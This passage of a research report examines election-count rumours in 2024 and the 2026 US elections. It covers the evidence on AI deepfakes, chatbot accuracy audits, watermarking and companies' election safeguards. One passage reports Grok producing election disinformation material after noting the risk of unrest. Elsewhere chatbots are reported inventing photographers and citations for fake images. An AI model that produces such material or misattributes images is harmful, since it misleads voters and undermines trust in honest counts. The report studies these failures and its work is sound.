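The question about Biden's 81 million votes grew into the largest rumour of the following days. About six hours after the first post, the far-right site ZeroHedge published a bar chart that put Harris 20 million votes behind Biden's 2020 total. Seven minutes later Dinesh D'Souza, who had made a film alleging fraud in that election, wrote that the missing voters had never existed. Bond (2024), in *2020’s debunked election fraud claims are coming back*, reported 20 million views for the ZeroHedge post and more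 than 22 million for a similar one by the YouTuber Benny Johnson.

The chart compared a finished count with an unfinished one. By Friday 8 November Harris had 69 million votes, which cut the gap to 12 million, and by 26 November she had more than 74 million. Some versions of the rumour said 15 million votes were missing instead of 20 million, depending on when someone had looked up her total. The rumour grew out of the slow count in 2024, but right-wing users applied it to the 2020 election. Some left-wing users took the same missing votes as a reason for a recount in 2024. Kate Starbird, who co-founded the University of Washington centre, told Bond that some people make a living from talking about election fraud and that they had little material in 2024.

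Fraud claims about the 2024 election itself faded after the result, with Arizona the main exception. Kari Lake, who had lost the governor's race two years before, was trailing Ruben Gallego in the US Senate race. Right-wing influencers asked how Trump could be leading in the state while Lake trailed, although some voters had chosen candidates from different parties. On 8 November Pima County reported the number of ballot pages counted instead of the number of ballots, each of which had two pages. It corrected the figure two hours later. Cercone (2024), in *No, Arizona election officials weren’t ‘caught’ and ‘jailed’ for ballot reporting error*, found that social media users had falsely claimed that election officials were jailed over the error.

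The Associated Press projected Gallego's win late on 11 November, six days after the vote. Catalini and Yoon (2024) explained in *Why AP called the Arizona Senate race for Ruben Gallego* that he led by nearly 73,000 votes with an estimated 181,000 ballots left, so Lake needed about 70 per cent of them. The activist Seth Keshel said that he had "zero concerns" about Trump's victory but that he saw signs of manipulation in other races in Wisconsin, Michigan and Nevada.

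After the Democrats lost, some of them looked for an explanation. Votebeat received emails asking whether Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, had altered the results, which it had not. Some posts urging Harris not to concede drew millions of views, but use of their main hashtag dropped after she conceded on Wednesday. Danielle Lee Tomson, who managed the University of Washington research, told Bond that the left had no comparable network of influencers and candidates to gather such claims and amplify them. Disappointment produced rumours, as the researchers had forecast, but they stayed scattered without leaders who wanted to spread them.

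### Motive and delay

The projection gave Trump's supporters the result they wanted, but it also ended most of the uncertainty. Allport and Postman's formula would predict fewer rumours from the reduced uncertainty alone, so the drop in rumours after the projection does not by itself show that motive mattered more than the wait for a result.

Arizona offers a better comparison, because voters there chose a president and a senator on the same ballots, which the same offices counted at the same pace. Right-wing suspicion nevertheless focused on the Senate race, where the Republican was behind. About a tenth of all American votes were still uncounted on 8 November, many of them in California and Washington state, but this did not revive claims that someone was stealing the presidency from Trump. A slow count was therefore not enough to sustain those claims. However, the two Arizona races also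 differed in importance, because Trump no longer needed the state to win.

A side does not have to be behind to claim fraud, either. Musk falsely claimed that Pennsylvania Democrats were trying to count non-citizens' votes in a close Senate race, which the Republican went on to win. A side that is ahead may also attack the uncounted ballots if they could make it lose the seat, as the crowd in Detroit did.

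Waiting for a result explains the 2020 sequence less well. According to the Center for an Informed Public, rumours about voting machines went viral only five days after the vote, just after the projection of Biden's victory, which should have calmed people if waiting was the cause. Trump's behaviour is also hard to explain by waiting. In 2024 he stopped warning of fraud as early returns began to favour him, according to ABC News' *Trump reverted to familiar playbook, sowing doubts about the voting* (2024), while many of his followers continued until the projection of his victory. After 2016, when he won the presidency but lost the popular vote, he blamed that loss on millions of illegal ballots.

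Before the election, some people had already planned to use a delay in the results to claim fraud. On 22 October a Threads user wrote that "the cheat has begun" because Michigan, Georgia and Pennsylvania would not have results on election night. O'Rourke (2024) rated this claim false in *No clear winner on election night*. Nobody can know how far the idea would have spread if Harris had taken a narrow lead on the third day, but given what happened in 2020, it probably would have spread widely. Delay seems to have mattered mostly because people with a motive could use it.

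### How small a part AI played

Tuquero and Cercone (2024), in *How PolitiFact fact-checked 2024 election claims on vote counting, mail ballots, machines*, reviewed 60 claims that PolitiFact had checked since early September. False claims about fraudulent counting were the most common, followed by claims about postal ballots and voting machines. About 70 per cent came from right-leaning speakers and 8 per cent from left-leaning ones. X was the source of 23 claims, and Meta's platforms were the source of 30. Journalists chose which claims to check, and PolitiFact had a fact-checking partnership with Meta but not with X, so the figures do not measure how common each kind of claim was.

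Tuquero found that most of the deception used ordinary text, misleading edits or real pictures out of context. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued misinformation during the campaign, found AI in about 6 per cent of its examples. Meta reported a figure under 1 per cent, but it compared AI content about elections, politics and social topics with all the misinformation that its partners had fact-checked, so the figure does not measure AI's share of election misinformation. The University of Washington memo of 8 November did not include AI fakes among the main post-election rumours.

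*Flood the gap* (2024), by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, says instead that the fears about AI and deepfakes largely came true. Its examples are foreign amplification of claims about non-citizens, buses full of voters and open panels on Milwaukee's tabulators. These support the intelligence agencies' warnings about foreign interference much better than they do the warnings about AI.

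The council expected more activity in the days after the vote from governments that disliked the result. Russia had been attacking Harris, so it had less reason to discredit a count that she lost. Iran had worked against Trump, so the result was unwelcome there, but the memo of 8 November attributes none of the main rumours to Iran.

### The argument that demand matters more than supply

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, give the fullest explanation of why AI mattered so little. They accept that AI makes false material cheaper to produce and more realistic, but argue that a fake has no effect until people see it. AI does not increase the attention available, so a fake must compete with everything else people could look at, including existing false stories.

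They argue that extra supply matters only if supply was limited before or if people wanted false stories they could not get. Neither was true of elections. Anyone can write a lie, slow down a video or miscaption a photograph, and most such material already goes unnoticed. People who consume a lot of misinformation differ from others mainly in how actively they look for it. They look because a story fits their loyalties, explains a grievance or is interesting if true, and a more realistic picture gives them none of these reasons.

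Simon and Altay say much the same about quality. Cheap fakes persist because they are "good enough" for people who care about the conclusion. Trust in the source also matters more than picture quality. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have more effect than a sharp one from an unknown account, because people expect the BBC to have checked it. People can even trust a video less if it looks too polished.

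The events of 2024 fit this argument well. ZeroHedge reached 20 million views with a bar chart, and Crowder's claim was a single sentence about trucks. Once Trump's supporters stopped wanting evidence of fraud, people posted less of it, although neither moderation nor detection had improved that night.

Another part of their case fits the counting period less well. They cite experiments showing how hard it is to change votes, including one in which about 1.7 million persuadable Americans saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. After the polls close, nobody can change a vote, and the danger is that people who already distrust the count will surround a building, threaten staff or refuse to accept the result. These people need less persuading, and most of them do not need a deepfake to convince them, so evidence that persuasion is difficult offers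 little reassurance.

Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI can also do harm. Voters who constantly hear that AI may corrupt an election may doubt an honest result, and the harm would be greatest in a close election. This is a fair warning to officials, but the agencies' statements about the three Russian videos probably carried less of that risk because they concerned specific fakes.

### What 2024 did not test

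The result was decisive and came quickly. The election supports Simon and Altay's claim that demand for fraud stories is necessary. But if that demand disappears on the first night, the rest of the count cannot show whether better fakes would make things worse while demand is high. The weeks after the 2020 election would have been a much harder test, but convincing AI generators were not widely available then.

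Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have a stronger effect in a "data void", where little other information is available, but they ask why an AI fake would do better there than a real clip. A close count can create such a void if officials are too busy to explain an incident. In Detroit and Taiwan, a fake was unnecessary because there was plenty of real footage that looked suspicious. A fake is more useful when nobody has filmed anything odd at the office where a race is being decided.

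Safeguards may also partly explain why so few fakes appeared. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told Tuquero that public attention, deepfake detection and outright bans had all mattered. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections, and Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. If Schiff is right, taking the threat seriously helped to limit the fakes, and relaxing the safeguards would be a mistake. But his evidence is thin. PolitiFact easily got Meta's tool to produce images supporting the false story about Haitians eating pets, and people who wanted to mislead voters had easier methods than AI.

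A few fakes can do harm that does not show up in an average. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* points to last-minute fabrications that are difficult to debunk, and to politicians who dismiss real evidence as AI. Trump did this in August 2024, when he falsely said a picture of a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. During a count, a party could likewise dismiss genuine footage of an official's mistake as AI-generated.

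The tools have also improved since 2024. Simon and Altay expected this, writing that propagandists may see little reason to settle for crude edits once a convincing deepfake takes minutes instead of days. They left open whether such deepfakes would persuade more people or look too perfect to believe. An increase in AI fakes alone would not refute them, since the new fakes might only replace older kinds. Stronger evidence against their view would be an AI fake that, during a close, unfinished count, drew in people whom captions and old footage had failed to reach.

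## What AI tools will produce, and what their makers have changed

In 2026 the leading AI chatbots rejected false claims that someone had rigged a count, but AI image generators, some of them inside the same products, made pictures to support those claims. The main evidence comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, which tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes both rounds.

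### Chatbots rejected the claims

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a test in which researchers put false claims to six chatbots: Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. The claims came from the profiles and posts of people who deny election results, and included rigged voting machines, mass fraud and fake ballots arriving after the polls close. All six chatbots rejected every claim, even when the researchers pressed them.

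Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven authors, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that he had feared chatbots would become a new source of conspiracy theories, because they tend to end up agreeing with a persistent user. In the test, they often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with the suspicion, then gave evidence against it. Norden thinks this persuades suspicious people better than bluntly contradicting them. But researchers played the suspicious users, so the test could not show whether a real sceptic would change their mind.

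The details were less reliable. Half of the answers contained a factual error or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error and one in three had a broken link or misleading citation, so about one in six had both. Claude rejected the idea that a single bribed worker could rig an election, but wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Ahmed calls this a minor mistake, but someone who believed it and then saw a live stream of a count with no observers in view could think they had caught a violation.

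Norden said many of the broken links led to federal web pages that the Trump administration had taken down. He did not know what chatbots would do if an agency they had long cited as reliable began publishing false claims about elections.

A second group obtained similar results in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published in September. The researchers put 50 leading questions based on false or misleading claims to each of six models in English. No model affirmed the claim in more than 4 per cent of its answers. Meta's Muse Spark took no clear position in 22 per cent of its answers and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 18 per cent. Another language model classified the answers, and the researchers checked 5 per cent of them by hand.

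Both tests used familiar claims that fact-checkers and officials had answered many times, whereas a rumour that starts outside a counting centre at two in the morning has no fact-check yet. Norden replied that new allegations nearly always reuse old themes, and the University of Washington's analysis of 568 rumours supports him. A chatbot can therefore explain why late batches of ballots are normal, but it can't work out from the theme alone what happened at a particular building that night.

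Tests that contain only false claims also cannot show how a chatbot treats true ones. For example, printers did fail in Maricopa County in 2022, and Honduras did leave thousands of tally sheets out of its early totals. A chatbot that dismissed every report of trouble with a count would score well on both tests but would have been wrong about both events.

### Every generator produced fakes

The Brennan Center researchers next asked AI tools for images, video and audio to support the same kinds of claim, and every tool produced some convincing fakes. One picture showed a person stuffing postal ballots into a drop box. Another showed a federal memo, on official-looking letterhead, that reported millions of ineligible voters. A third showed a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. Norden said the tools often added details nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials,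 which made the fakes more believable.

Most of the chatbots refused to help produce such material in bulk, saying it would spread disinformation. The exception was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest, noted that its rules did not list election disinformation as forbidden, and then complied. In later runs it complied without mentioning the rules.

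Some tools complied only partly. Runway, an image and video generator, once produced a scene of someone tampering with ordinary letters instead of ballots. Ahmed considers such a substitution a weak barrier and thinks an outright refusal would sometimes be better.

Every tool produced fakes, but that does not show how often each one refused. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, from the 2024 campaign, did report a rate, finding that Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator produced election disinformation in 41 per cent of its tests. It used different requests and older tools, so comparing the two studies would not show whether generators have become more likely to produce fakes.

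The October retest is better evidence of change because the researchers repeated their earlier image requests on the same six generators. The table combines Ahmed's account with EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Product | First round | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes, and its faster version was less strict than its slower one | Drew cartoons or refused |
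| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark, but kept an invisible one |
| Meta AI | Refused in April to make a fake executive order on postal voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fakes | Changed little |

Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. The results are more mixed than the title suggests, since one product became stricter, two became laxer and three stayed much the same. The change that Ahmed reports at Meta is a reversal on a single request. Image generators can give different results on different days, so this is weaker evidence than ChatGPT's consistent switch to cartoons.

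OpenAI made that switch deliberately. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) quotes Josh Lawson, the company's head of civic and strategic risk, as saying that ChatGPT turns requests for realistic scenes of voter interference into cartoons so that nobody can use them to deceive. In the month before the 2024 vote, the company refused more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates, according to Greene et al. (2025). The switch to cartoons suits the counting period better, because rumours about a count are mostly about ballots, boxes and anonymous workers, which a filter for candidates' faces would miss.

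### More fakes, better fakes, faster fakes, local fakes

AI could affect rumours during a count by making fakes more numerous, more realistic, faster to produce or tailored to a particular place. Researchers often discuss these effects together, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The best recent evidence on volume comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. It describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to plant news articles and post comments in bulk, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Radio Farda reported that the articles appeared in 12 online outlets. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI concluded that AI gave the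 operators greater scale, efficiency and fluency.

A hundred articles is only about 14 for each invented journalist, which one human writer could produce in a few weeks. Persuading editors to publish them was the greater achievement. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles read so authentically that legitimate outlets accepted them. The case is therefore better evidence that AI improves foreign propagandists' English than that it floods the public with material. The articles were about international politics, not the counting of votes.

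Before the midterms there was little sign of a large number of new false stories. By 26 October NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found 32 false claims about the elections, 14 of them alleging fraud. The 32 claims had appeared 432 times across 12 platforms, an average of 13.5 times each. NewsGuard did not establish how many involved AI, but its figures show people repeating a short list of claims, which they can do without AI. This is consistent with Simon and Altay's argument about supply.

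There is good evidence that the fakes have become more realistic. Norden said that garbled writing might have given away a fake document a couple of years earlier, but that the text was now "super convincing". Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, writes that people can hardly ever tell AI images from genuine ones, though he cites no study of this. The Brennan Center's researchers showed their fakes to chatbots, not to voters. It would be more useful to test whether people, including those who already expect fraud, can tell real footage of counting rooms from AI footage.

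Those people may not need better fakes than they already have. But a local reporter or a judge has to decide quickly whether an event really happened, and a realistic fake could mislead them where a crude edit would not.

The evidence on speed comes from an older case, a January 2024 robocall to US voters that imitated Joe Biden's voice. PolitiFact reported that the New Orleans street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost one dollar. At that speed, someone could make a fake between two updates of a running total. Officials may take much longer to reply. In Detroit, a full correction of the wagon story took about a day.

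Putting a false caption on a real video takes only seconds, so AI saves time only when someone wants a picture of an event that nobody has filmed. Nobody seems to have measured whether such fakes spread before ordinary rumours do during a count.

Local detail could be the effect of AI tools that matters most during a count, but it has the least evidence. Rumours are usually about a named building and a particular batch of ballots. A county clerk can immediately expose a fake that shows the wrong ballot design or the wrong kind of scanner. A fake that got these details right would take longer to refute, because staff would have to establish that the event in the picture never happened.

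The tools can add official trappings such as government seals, but the fakes that Ahmed and Norden describe depict federal documents and generic drop boxes, not the ballots of a named county. ISD's audit also gives some reason to doubt how well AI models know local procedures, because the models often gave outdated or incomplete answers about state rules. Bode and Groome mention that AI could also help election officials write material for their own jurisdictions quickly, if they had the staff and training to use it.

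### Labels that most chatbots did not read

AI companies mark their output in several ways. Provenance data records how a file was made, including whether AI was used. The main standard, C2PA, stores this record in the file's metadata, alongside details such as the date. A visible watermark is a mark on the picture. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern that software can detect but people cannot see.

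Only a visible watermark helps people who scroll through a feed without stopping to check. C2PA metadata and SynthID need software to detect them. OpenAI adds both to its images and offers a public tool that checks for them. According to Bernard, OpenAI acknowledges that a determined person can remove them. When Gemini stopped adding a visible watermark, Google's software could still identify the pictures, but ordinary viewers no longer had a warning they could see without checking.

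California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, made some of this compulsory. Companies must put provenance data in the images their tools generate and give the public free tools for detecting synthetic media. But Norden pointed out that the law does not require one company's data to be readable by another company's tool. A voter who receives a suspicious picture from a friend may not know which company's software made it, and so would have to try several detectors. Norden would like a common standard, or a tool that reads every company's data.

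Many people will ask a chatbot instead. The Brennan Center researchers showed chatbots the fakes from their tests and asked whether they were authentic. Most of the chatbots were wrong, even about pictures they had generated themselves. Some linked a fake to a real event or credited it to a real photographer. When the researchers tried again after the law took effect, most chatbots still did not look for the labels it requires, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026).

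Much of the failure arises because a chatbot that does not check a picture's metadata or watermark has to judge it by its contents, and a realistic fake contains few clues. The chatbot also generally has no record of the images it has made for other users, so it has no advantage in recognising them. The confident stories about photographers came from the same tendency to invent plausible details that produces false citations.

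Norden described one exception, Gemini, which began to read the metadata after 2 August and became better at identifying AI images. It also became more cautious, reporting whether it had found a label and advising the user to look for other evidence. This is the right approach, because although a label is strong evidence that AI made or altered a picture, a picture without one might be genuine, might have lost its label or might come from a tool that never added one.

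### Real footage that people call fake

Dismissing genuine images as fake could do as much harm during a count as believing fake ones. In 2024, Taiwan's election commission made this mistake about a polling-station clip, and Donald Trump made it about a crowd photograph. Election officials would also suffer if people dismissed genuine footage that cleared them. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* accepts that the worst fears about 2024 did not come true but argues that misuse of AI is gradually eroding trust in elections.

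The Brennan Center's detection results mostly concern fakes that chatbots accepted as real. A chatbot that called every picture AI-generated would score perfectly on those fakes but be useless in a counting room. How often a chatbot flags genuine footage as fake also matters, especially when most of the footage is genuine.

Suppose 1,000 suspicious clips circulate during a count and 20 of them were made with AI. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real clips. It would flag 18 fakes and 49 real clips, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but most of the misleading clips in Detroit, Phoenix and Taiwan were real footage, so the imbalance would be similar in a real count.

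Provenance labels largely avoid this problem, because a phone video of a polling station should not carry a mark from an AI generator. But they cannot prove that the video is presented accurately, because its caption may give the wrong town or omit that an observer corrected the mistake.

### Asking a chatbot about the election

Estimates of how many Americans get election information from AI vary widely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 per cent of adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center that put the figure for AI at 40 per cent. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap. Many more people see AI without seeking it out, since 65 per cent of Americans encounter AI summaries in search results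 at least sometimes. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5 and 18 per cent of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most were requests for facts rather than for advice on whom to support.

ISD's audit tested those factual answers in detail. In June 2026 de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, once in English and once in Spanish, so each model's English score is based on 150 answers. They graded each response against full answers they had written beforehand from official sources.

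| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 |

Overall, 71 per cent of the English answers were accurate and complete. Another 16 per cent were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November in two answers. Of the Spanish answers, 18 per cent were outdated or wrong.

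Other audits give very different figures. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that answers to most questions about the time, place and manner of voting were accurate about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, but less often in Spanish. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) reports a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which the rate of basic errors reached 48 per cent. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers about 63 close contests and also reports large differences between products and between English and Spanish.

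Part of the disagreement comes from how each study defines an error. If an incomplete answer counts as correct, ISD's English score rises from 71 to about 88 per cent, much closer to Greene's. ISD also chose states where the rules had changed or were in dispute, which made outdated answers more likely. It tested five of the six models through the connections that software developers use, so voters using the ordinary apps may have received different answers.

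These audits cover how to vote, but people mostly ask other questions after the polls close. When nobody has projected a winner, the correct answer to "who won?" is that nobody knows yet. A chatbot could instead name the leader in an hours-old article as the winner, or report the result of an earlier election. ISD found an error similar to the second in DeepSeek, which based a fifth of its English answers on past elections. But an audit in June cannot show how often chatbots would misreport an undecided race in November.

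An earlier case shows how AI tools can fail when the facts are changing quickly. Clapman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok Spreads False Election Information* that in the summer of 2024 Grok gave users of X the false information that Kamala Harris could not become the Democratic presidential candidate. The party was changing its candidate, so, as during a vote count, information from a week earlier could be wrong.

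Two people may also receive different answers to the same question. The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, had 160 ChatGPT users ask about the election from their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November. With the memory of past conversations switched on, answers shifted slightly towards the user's party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. If a shift of this size occurs during a count, it would be too small to change which candidate an answer names as the winner. It would probably change the emphasis, perhaps giving one user more about observers' complaints and another more about safeguards. The project did not test this, because it finished collecting answers on Election Day.

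McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. The Princeton project found that only two of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation, so such recommendations seem to be rare, at least from ChatGPT.

### What the companies promised for 2026

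The safest way for an AI tool to answer a question about results is to pass on figures from an organisation that follows the count. The table shows how far five companies had committed to doing this, and to labelling AI media, before the midterms. It is based mainly on Bernard's comparison in June, with later details from Ahmed and WPXI.

| Company | Election information | AI-made media |
|---|---|---|
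| OpenAI | Results from the Associated Press, and voting procedures from the non-profit Democracy Works | C2PA, SynthID and a public checking tool, with cartoons in place of realistic scenes of voter interference |
| Google | Links to official resources | SynthID on its generators' output, which Gemini can detect |
| Anthropic | Web search, and a banner that links to Democracy Works' voting guide | Offers no image, video or audio generator |
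| Meta | No published plan for its chatbot | C2PA used to label posts, but no published election safeguards for Meta AI |
| xAI | No clear election policy | No clear election policy |

OpenAI's commitment is the most useful for the counting period because it covers results specifically. CyberScoop reports that one of the five parts of the company's plan for the midterms is reliable information about voting and results. The arrangement with the Associated Press also covers Brazil. If the agency has not projected a winner, ChatGPT has a clear basis for saying the race is undecided. But the feed does not show why a lead has changed or whether a video from the counting room is real.

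Other commitments are narrower. Anthropic's banner helps people register or find a polling place, which no longer matters once voting ends. Google's main search page showed no AI summary when Bernard tried an election query in June, though other researchers have collected such summaries on election questions. Perplexity ran a page of Associated Press results in 2024 but was not running it when Bernard checked.

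The published policies also match the test results only loosely. Google invented SynthID, and by August Gemini was the best of the tested chatbots at recognising AI images. But by October Google's generator was making more realistic fakes without a visible mark. Anthropic has no image generator to restrict, but its model ranked fourth of six in ISD's audit of voting information. OpenAI had the fullest plan, and it got the best results in both that audit and the October retest. That fits the view that safeguards depend largely on how much effort a company makes, though six companies are too few to prove it.

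In 2024 the large technology companies jointly promised in Munich to limit AI's effect on elections. Norden said the agreement's website seemed to have gone and he had seen no recent reports on whether the companies were keeping their promises. He blamed a changed political climate, in which many of them were no longer held to those promises. All the AI companies the Brennan Center had contacted by mid-August were willing to discuss its findings.

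OpenAI opened an election operations centre before the midterms and planned to keep it running until officials had counted all the votes. Its staff can act only on the fakes they find or hear about. During a count, election officials are often the only people who can tell at a glance that a picture of their own building is fake. But at a meeting described by Bode and Groome, the policy analyst Isabel Linzer said there was a sizeable gap in communication between AI companies and election officials.

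## The US elections of 2026: California's June primary and the November midterms

Californians voted on 2 June 2026 in primary elections, which decide who will be on the ballot in November. Two days later they were still waiting for the results of the most prominent contests, for governor and for mayor of Los Angeles, according to the Associated Press article *California's slow ballot count makes it a target for critics* (Riccardi, 2026). President Donald Trump said the election was rigged and announced a Justice Department investigation. State officials rejected the accusation.

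### Why California's count is slow

California mailed about 23 million ballots for the primary. Many people never return theirs, but most Californians who vote use these ballots. Staff must check the signature on each envelope before opening it. The state also accepts ballots that arrive up to seven days after Election Day if voters posted them in time. When Riccardi's article appeared on 4 June, valid ballots could still arrive until 9 June, and officials could only estimate how many votes were left to count.

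The top-two primary can prolong the wait further. The two leading candidates for governor go through to November, whatever their party, so the outcome can remain unclear if second and third place are close, even when the leader is far ahead. Suppose the third-placed candidate trails the second by 40,000 votes with two million ballots left to count, and 600,000 of those will go to one of these two candidates. The third-placed candidate needs about 320,000 of them, or 53 per cent, to draw level. A modest difference between early and late voters could produce that share.

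Late-counted ballots in California have tended to favour Democrats, so a Republican who is second on election night may slip to third. People who expect the early order to last will find this suspicious, as many Bolivians found a similar shift in 2019. But the signature checks and the seven-day window slow the count whoever is ahead, so evidence of rigging would have to come from the counties' records.

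Trump had also made this accusation while people were still voting. In November 2025, he called a vote on the state's congressional maps "rigged", according to *Fact-checking Trump's claims on mail-in voting in California* (Landers, 2025). The measure passed comfortably. The slow count in June gave him another occasion to make the claim.

There was more reason to take his announcement of an investigation seriously than there would have been a year earlier, because in January 2026 FBI agents had searched the election office of Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. By November, there was a real precedent for the raids described in false stories about federal agents at election sites, and one of those stories used a photograph of the Fulton County search.

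### Rumours before there was anything to count

By the last week of October, people were already sharing posts claiming that touchscreen voting machines were changing Democratic votes to Republican ones. Election officials told AP that the cause was nearly always a voter's mistake or a screen that needed recalibrating, and that complaints were no more common than in earlier years. The machines in most of these posts print a paper record that the voter can check before it is counted. AP's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026) quotes David Becker, who runs a non-profit that works with election officials, as saying "almost all" such claims come from "understandable human error".

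New false claims appeared at a modest pace before the vote. NewsGuard had tracked 382 appearances of 27 false claims by 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). X carried 55 per cent of those appearances, and 14 of the 27 claims had started there. Over the next week, NewsGuard added only five claims and 50 appearances, about seven appearances a day.

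Before counting began in the midterms, a fake post circulated in which Trump, supposedly writing on his platform Truth Social, declared victory and called counting ballots a waste of time. Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026) reported two days before the vote that the fact-checking site Lead Stories had searched his account and an independent archive of his posts and found nothing like it. The fake was plausible because Trump had declared victory in the 2020 election before the count was finished. It could have been made without AI, since anyone can type words into a picture of a post.

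### Broken scanners in Westchester County

The largest controversy of Election Day began in Westchester, a heavily Democratic county north of New York City. Soon after polls opened at 6 a.m. on 3 November, scanners across the county began rejecting ballots. Westchester makes up much of a closely fought House district that the Republican Mike Lawler was defending against the Democrat Cait Conley. Poll workers put the rejected ballots into orange emergency bags to be counted later, according to *‘How the left steals elections’* (Rivas, 2026), an article for Democracy Docket, a voting-rights news site founded by a Democratic lawyer.

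X gives every post an identification number that encodes the time of posting, so the first accusations can be dated to the minute. The table combines those times with news reports.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November, soon after 6 a.m. | Scanners begin rejecting ballots |
| 7:13 a.m. | Claudia Tenney, a Republican member of Congress, writes that New York Democrats will do anything to cheat |
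| 7:44 a.m. | Conley urges voters not to be discouraged |
| 8:05 a.m. | The conservative commentator Katie Miller posts that this is "how the Left steals elections" |
| 8:10 a.m. | The activist Scott Presler accuses officials of trying to steal the election |
| 8:14 a.m. | A local business newspaper publishes its first report of the fault |
| 1:39 p.m. | Scripps News reports a problem with the barcode on the ballots |
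| 4 November, 11 a.m. | Staff start counting the bagged ballots in the village of Ardsley |

Tenney made her accusation a little over an hour into a 15-hour voting day, when nobody was yet waiting for results. The delay to the count became known only later, after a judge let officials move thousands of ballots to a secure warehouse. A broken scanner led to both the accusation and the delay. Faulty tabulators had also set off rumours in Maricopa County in 2022 and Cambria County in 2024.

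AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) quotes a post suggesting that Democrats had built up an early lead and were now stopping people from voting on the day "when more Republicans typically vote". The ballots in the bags probably did lean more Republican than the county's early votes, but people could still vote, and staff counted those ballots. Breaking the scanners in a Democratic stronghold would also be a risky way to help a Democrat, because anyone who gave up and went home was likely to be a Conley voter.

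Officials damaged their own case by changing their explanation. *NY's Westchester County Removes, Then Changes, Reason for Ballot Box Failure* (Bannister, 2026), an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, reports that the county elections board gave one reason for the fault, took it down for a time and then gave another. *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County* (O'Bier, 2026) traced the trouble to the printed barcodes, while AP called it a programming glitch. These could describe the same fault, because someone has to program the scanners to recognise the ballots. Still, a voter who saw the explanation vanish from an official page had some reason to wonder, and the NewsBusters story about the change was accurate.

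The most useful correction came from Lawler. "There’s no shenanigans going on here," he told reporters, although he stood to lose his seat and could have used the fault as an excuse. He also told voters to stay in line. Kari Lake had responded to a similar failure in 2022 by passing on voters' suspicions. No one has measured how many people shared the Westchester rumour, or for how long, so it is unclear whether Lawler calmed things down.

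Rivas expected a second wave of accusations if an early lead for Lawler shrank as Westchester's votes came in. Staff were still counting the ballots on Wednesday, according to CBS News' *Ballots in Westchester County being counted after scanner issue on Election Day* (2026). But all the accusations that Rivas and AP documented date from before the polls closed, so they don't show whether such a shift produced new ones.

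### Two FBI raids that never happened

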